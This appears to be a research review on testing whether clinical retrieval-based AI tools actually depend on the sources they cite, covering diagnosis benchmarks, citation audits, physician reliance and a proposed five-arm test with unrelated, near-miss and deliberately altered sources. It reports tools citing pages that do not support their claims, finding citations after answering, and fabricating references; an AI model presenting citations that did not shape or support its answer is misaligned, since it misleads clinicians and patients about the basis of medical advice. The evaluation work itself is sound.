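These benchmarks probably overstate how much an off-topic document would distract a model. Exam questions rarely contain pointless details, so a model may have learned to treat every sentence about a patient as a clue. It is probably less likely to treat a separate document that way, especially if told that some documents may be irrelevant.

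*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) provides evidence on more recent commercial models, using a different kind of test. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, answered requests about electronic health records. Their average success rate fell from 62.2% on ordinary requests to 37.9% when the records were missing or did not fit the request. GPT-4.1 returned an empty answer to 80.6% of the faulty requests, but only about a third of those answers passed a check on the evidence. Newer models evidently still have trouble when the evidence they need is missing, although this test doesn't show how they would respond to documents on another subject.

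### Diagnostic criteria in psychiatric prompts

Recent studies of depression and psychiatric diagnosis have put example cases or diagnostic criteria in the prompt, but none of the comparisons described below includes an unrelated source.

Xian, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on transcripts of English and Chinese interviews. In the arm they call "knowledge-enhanced", the added knowledge was a set of example interviews from the other language's dataset rather than diagnostic criteria. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person with depression higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

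| Measure | English, no examples | English, with examples | Chinese, no examples | Chinese, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Share of depressed people identified | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of others correctly cleared | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Adding the examples hardly changed AUC within either language. The rise from 0.83 to 0.99 described in the paper's text compares the English interviews with the Chinese ones. With the examples, the model said "depressed" more readily. It identified more of the depressed English speakers, but it also wrongly flagged about eight more of the 52 healthy Chinese speakers. The model may simply have lowered its threshold in both languages, although a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the examples were helpful in English and harmful in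 Chinese. Using example interviews on another subject would show whether the threshold moves regardless of what the examples contain.

Prompt changes with no clinical content can alter how many people a model flags as depressed. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", each of which rated 189 interviews. Some versions asked the model to choose a letter for how often a symptom occurred. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the patients explained 10.5%. If a checklist raises a depression tool's accuracy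 by a few points, a surface cue could therefore plausibly explain the gain instead of the checklist's clinical content.

Lin also ran a test similar to an irrelevant-source control, but it removed content from the interview instead of from a source. The models saw only the interviewer's side of the conversation. Their median AUC was 0.59, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance, probably because an interviewer's follow-up questions partly reveal what the patient has said.

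Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MoodAngels*, gave a model the DSM-5 criteria. Their system searches a database for the five criteria that best match a patient's medical record, then decides whether the patient has a mood disorder. On 561 hospital cases, its simplest version was 12.3% more accurate than GPT-4o with a plain prompt. But the system also analysed patients' answers to 16 selected questions from psychiatric scales, while plain GPT-4o received only overall scores, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the criteria contributed.

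The presence of criteria in the prompt might also have acted as a cue. The 315 people in the test without a mental disorder had no medical records, so the system presumably had nothing to match with the criteria for them. If so, the presence of criteria would have suggested that the person had some disorder. A control could give each patient with a record the criteria that the search had picked for a different patient. This would keep the cue but remove the match between patient and criteria. If accuracy stayed the same, the content of the criteria probably didn't cause the gain.

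Current models may not need to see the criteria for straightforward cases. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests models on 24,750 invented cases covering 23 disorders, without giving them the DSM-5 text. GPT-5.1 correctly diagnosed 94.4% of the cases written like medical charts with complete information. When a case fitted two diagnoses equally well, it named both only 22.5% of the time. A DSM-5 list could add at most a few percentage points on the clear cases. It could help more with the ambiguous ones, though the difficulty there may be applying the criteria rather than remembering them.

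*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* used real patient records, but its prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis and supplied no criteria, so it had only a no-source arm. The closest use of the control in depression research is still the vocal nodules list that Song and colleagues gave to a model grading explanations. Testing a diagnostic model the same way would require little more than a second checklist and another run through the same cases.

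## What the control can show about a clinical tool

Suppose a doctor asks a retrieval-based tool how often to test a patient's kidney function after the patient starts a drug. The tool answers "every three months" and cites a guideline. The company that sells the tool probably wants the doctor to believe that the answer is accurate, that it depends on the guideline, and that the doctor can check it.

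One of these claims can be true when another is false. If the guideline is out of date, the tool may follow it and quote the exact sentence but still give a wrong answer. If the model learned the three-month interval in training and the search returned a paper on skin cancer, the answer is right, but it doesn't depend on the paper and the doctor can't check it there. If the tool took the interval from the right guideline and cites the whole 300-page document, the answer is accurate and grounded, but a busy doctor may never find the sentence that supports it.

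An irrelevant-source control tests only whether answers depend on the source. A tool with a large relevance effect can still often be wrong, and its citations can be hard to use. Likewise, the vocal nodules test showed that a grader model used its checklist, not that any tool diagnoses depression accurately.

Accuracy is in dispute even for OpenEvidence, a widely used tool that answers clinicians' questions from retrieved medical literature. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared its answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in a blinded test. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone Health with the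 opposite result. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey. They note that the NYU study took its questions from an enterprise version of ChatGPT. Each kind of tool may do best on the questions its own users ask. The three general models in Feng and colleagues' study could also search the web, so the comparison doesn't show what retrieval contributed.

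### Citation audits

A citation audit compares the statements in an answer with the sources that the tool cites for them. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and web references, and has a language model judge whether the references support the answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this audit, the references failed to fully support half or more of the responses. This count is strict because one unsupported statement fails a response. If references supported 95% of statements, independently of one another, a response with ten statements would pass only about 60% of the time.

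Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, counted individual statements instead. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, a consumer product that shows generated summaries above the search results. About a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Of the cited statements that the researchers could check, an estimated 56.7% were supported by a cited page (95% interval 45.3 to 68.6). When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

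Agnoli and colleagues call this measure grounding, but it shows only whether a page supports a statement, which a page can do without having influenced it. They also graded the overviews for accuracy and completeness, using criteria written by physicians. These scores had almost no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points).

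The researchers suggest three possible reasons: the pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus, the model may rely mostly on parametric knowledge, or the system may write an answer first and then look for pages that match it. They add that telling these apart would require comparing answers with and without retrieval. That comparison would help, but separating the presence effect from the relevance effect would also require an arm with unrelated pages.

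Noise could also hide a real relation. Each overview with citations had only about four checkable statements, and the classifier that judged them agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, so the support rate for any one overview is a rough estimate. The overviews without citations also answered longer and riskier questions on average, which makes comparing the two groups less informative.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when models have suitable sources and must quote them word for word. Fourteen models answered 222 invented questions using sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The table gives percentages of each model's claims:

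| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted accurately, but its quotations often supported only part of its claim. For the last column, the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read for passages that supported the whole claim, and usually found them. Most of its claims therefore agreed with the guidelines, but a doctor often couldn't confirm them from the quotations. The search also shows that someone can find a good quotation after an answer is written, so a matching quotation doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

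Some audits of OpenEvidence have checked only whether its references exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not assess whether the references supported the tool's claims. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabrications. A real paper can still be irrelevant, so the citation audit in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) has a separate category for real PubMed papers from unrelated medical fields.

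Some evidence also suggests that OpenEvidence can misread the papers it cites. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from health librarians in Wisconsin, describes a pharmacy study that found inaccuracies in the tool's summaries of its sources. It is hard to say how common such errors are. According to the notice, research has largely overlooked them, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, describes the evidence on the tool as heterogeneous.

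### Whether clinicians check

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians open the sources. Most of the OpenEvidence-using doctors interviewed by NBC News said they click on the links only when a result is unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. In the survey *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of medical students and residents said they compare AI output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always. Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, mostly relied on guidelines and their own knowledge, and opening the model's sources was one method among several. These are all self-reports, and records of actual clicks would be better evidence.

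Clinicians' ratings aren't a good substitute for checking. Ben Shitrit, Idan and Volevich found that physicians' satisfaction with answers did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature. In Feng and colleagues' main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources, although the physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations. The physicians also hardly agreed on which answers were easier to verify, with agreement of 9% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

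Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when doctors do look at the sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions by themselves, then saw the answer and citations from a retrieval-based tool called CORA. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows the cases where switching to CORA's answer, or refusing to, made the difference between right and wrong:

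| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they would check unexpected results, and an answer that contradicts the doctor's own is unexpected. Checking may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the apparent support at random, so wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been more plausible. Showing different physicians the same wrong answer with and without a supportive citation would separate the effect of the citation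 from the effect of the answer's plausibility.

### When a tool ignores its source

If a tool does equally well with relevant and unrelated text, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is good news.

On one view, a safe tool should ignore a poor or irrelevant source and answer from what the model learned in training, just as a doctor who receives the wrong patient's chart should put it aside. Medical searches often return poor material (Kim, Sohn and colleagues judged only 22% of passages relevant), and a tool that followed all of it would harm patients. The models that Mo and colleagues tested relied on trial reports so readily that they accepted evidence for mustard gas as a treatment.

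On the other view, a tool that answers equally well without its evidence shouldn't present that evidence as the basis of its answer. A doctor who sees a guideline cited under a recommendation will probably assume the tool used it. If the recommendation came from training instead, the tool may keep giving the old advice after the guideline changes, while citing the new edition.

Citations are also less informative when a system searches for them after answering, because it will find papers that agree with many wrong answers too. CORA retrieves documents before it answers. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between support and accuracy in Google's overviews. The two studies measured support differently, so the contrast is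 only suggestive.

Both views can be right, because the first is mainly about the answer and the second about the citation. If the search in the kidney example returns a paper on skin cancer, the tool could give the usual interval of three months and note that it found no document on the question and is answering from general knowledge. That should satisfy both sides. Giving the same interval but citing the skin cancer paper would satisfy only the first.

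The harder case is a relevant guideline that supports the answer the model would have given without it. The guideline is still a good reason to believe the answer, just as a reference book is good evidence for a dose the pharmacist already remembers. The remaining dispute is whether the "basis" of an answer means what produced it or what justifies it. For a doctor treating one patient, the justification probably matters more, and it would be fair to cite the guideline as agreeing with the answer. But a developer who promises that updating the document library will update the advice is making a claim about what produces the answers, and the best way to test that claim is to alter a source.

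### A test with five arms

A developer could test all this on a fixed set of cases, each with a question, a correct answer and four prepared sources. The tool answers every question five times, with only the source changing. The developer should swap the text after the search step, so that it reaches the model in the usual place and format. A hospital that buys a closed tool may not have access to that step, in which case it would need the vendor to run the test. The table applies the five arms to the kidney question:

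| Arm | Text supplied | Desired answer | Desired citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | None | "Every three months", labelled as general knowledge, or a refusal if the tool promises only sourced answers | None |
| Unrelated source | A skin cancer guideline | The same as with no source, plus a statement that the document doesn't answer the question | None |
| Near-miss source | A guideline for a similar drug that needs yearly tests | A statement that the document is about another drug, with no recommendation of yearly tests for this one | None, unless the answer explains the mismatch |
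| Relevant source | The right guideline | "Every three months" | The sentence that gives the interval |
| Altered source | The right guideline with "three" changed to "five" | A report that the guideline says five months, with a warning that this differs from usual advice | The altered sentence |

The altered arm needs two kinds of change. A modest change, such as replacing three months with five, tests whether the tool uses the document. A dangerous change, such as replacing the normal dose with ten times that amount, tests whether the tool flags unsafe content. In both cases the tool should report accurately what the document says, but it should also advise against acting on the dangerous dose. The worst result would be an answer of "three months" that cites the sentence saying five. The developer should run this arm on a separate copy of the tool so that no altered text can reach a clinician.

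A test should have a separate arm for near-miss sources because search systems return them so often. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, had a model describe both the likely answer to a medical question and the most plausible wrong one, then searched for documents close to the first and far from the second. With this method, a small Llama model's average accuracy across three sets of questions rose to 55.0%, from 38.2% with ordinary retrieval. A search based only on the likely answer reached 47.7%, so avoiding the wrong alternative may account for about 7 of the 17 points. Testers could find near-miss documents by searching for ones close to the description of the wrong answer instead.

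The cases should include some that the model can't answer from training. Adding CORA's retrieval to GPT-5 raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points on established exam questions, but by 3.4 points on questions from case reports published after its training. Both comparisons cover only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. Questions about a hospital's own protocols would be even better, since a model is unlikely to have learned which antibiotic that hospital tries first. Without the protocol, the tool should respond that it can't answer.

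Developers also need to decide beforehand whether the tool may answer from general knowledge. If it may not, refusing to answer when the passages are off-topic is good behaviour, even though it lowers accuracy, as it did for Fasolino's model. Scoring refusals separately from wrong answers shows which of the two lowered accuracy. A tool that always refuses to answer would score perfectly with unrelated sources, so testers should also count how often it refuses when the relevant source contains the answer.

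Some relevant documents should not answer the question, because real ones often don't. The reviewers in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) sorted poorly supported answers by cause: the tool found the right document but misused it, the tool failed to find it, or the information wasn't in the patient's record. A test that supplies the documents directly can't detect search failures, so developers should also run the same cases with the tool's own search switched on.

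The same reviewers judged whether citations supported an answer separately from whether the answer was correct. This is a sensible rule for all five arms, because a citation in the altered arm may directly support a false answer, and a single quality score would hide that. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* offers a useful scale for support: direct, qualified, extrapolated, contradicted, not addressed, or source unavailable.

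Comparing relevant with unrelated sources may take hundreds of cases. The arm with altered sources can be much smaller, because 100 cases are enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often the tool follows the change.

### US guidance on clinical decision support

US law excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that one of its purposes is to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is final but not binding. The FDA would consider a tool that fails the fourth criterion a device, but failing it doesn't make the tool illegal.

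To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the information it needs, how it arrives at recommendations, and how they validated it. They should identify the sources, for example with a guideline's date or version, and the output should show when patient data is missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

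None of these recommendations involves replacing the source to see whether the answer changes. The closest is that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, which could show whether doctors can find and understand the guideline behind the tool's recommendation. But a tool could pass even if its model had written the recommendation from parametric knowledge. The FDA also says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching patient data to guideline criteria. An explanation that describes such matching would be false if the guideline had no influence on the answer, and a five-arm test could reveal that.

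The guidance, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), connects the criterion to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. According to the guidance, this bias grows when there is too little time to consider other information. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate each citation, but they were still more likely to give up correct answers when the citations appeared to offer support. Time to review the basis for a recommendation may not be enough if that basis looks convincing but is wrong.

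The guidance applies only in the United States, and it does not describe other requirements the FDA may impose on software that counts as a device. A hospital could ask for the results of a five-arm test before it buys a tool, without waiting for a regulator.
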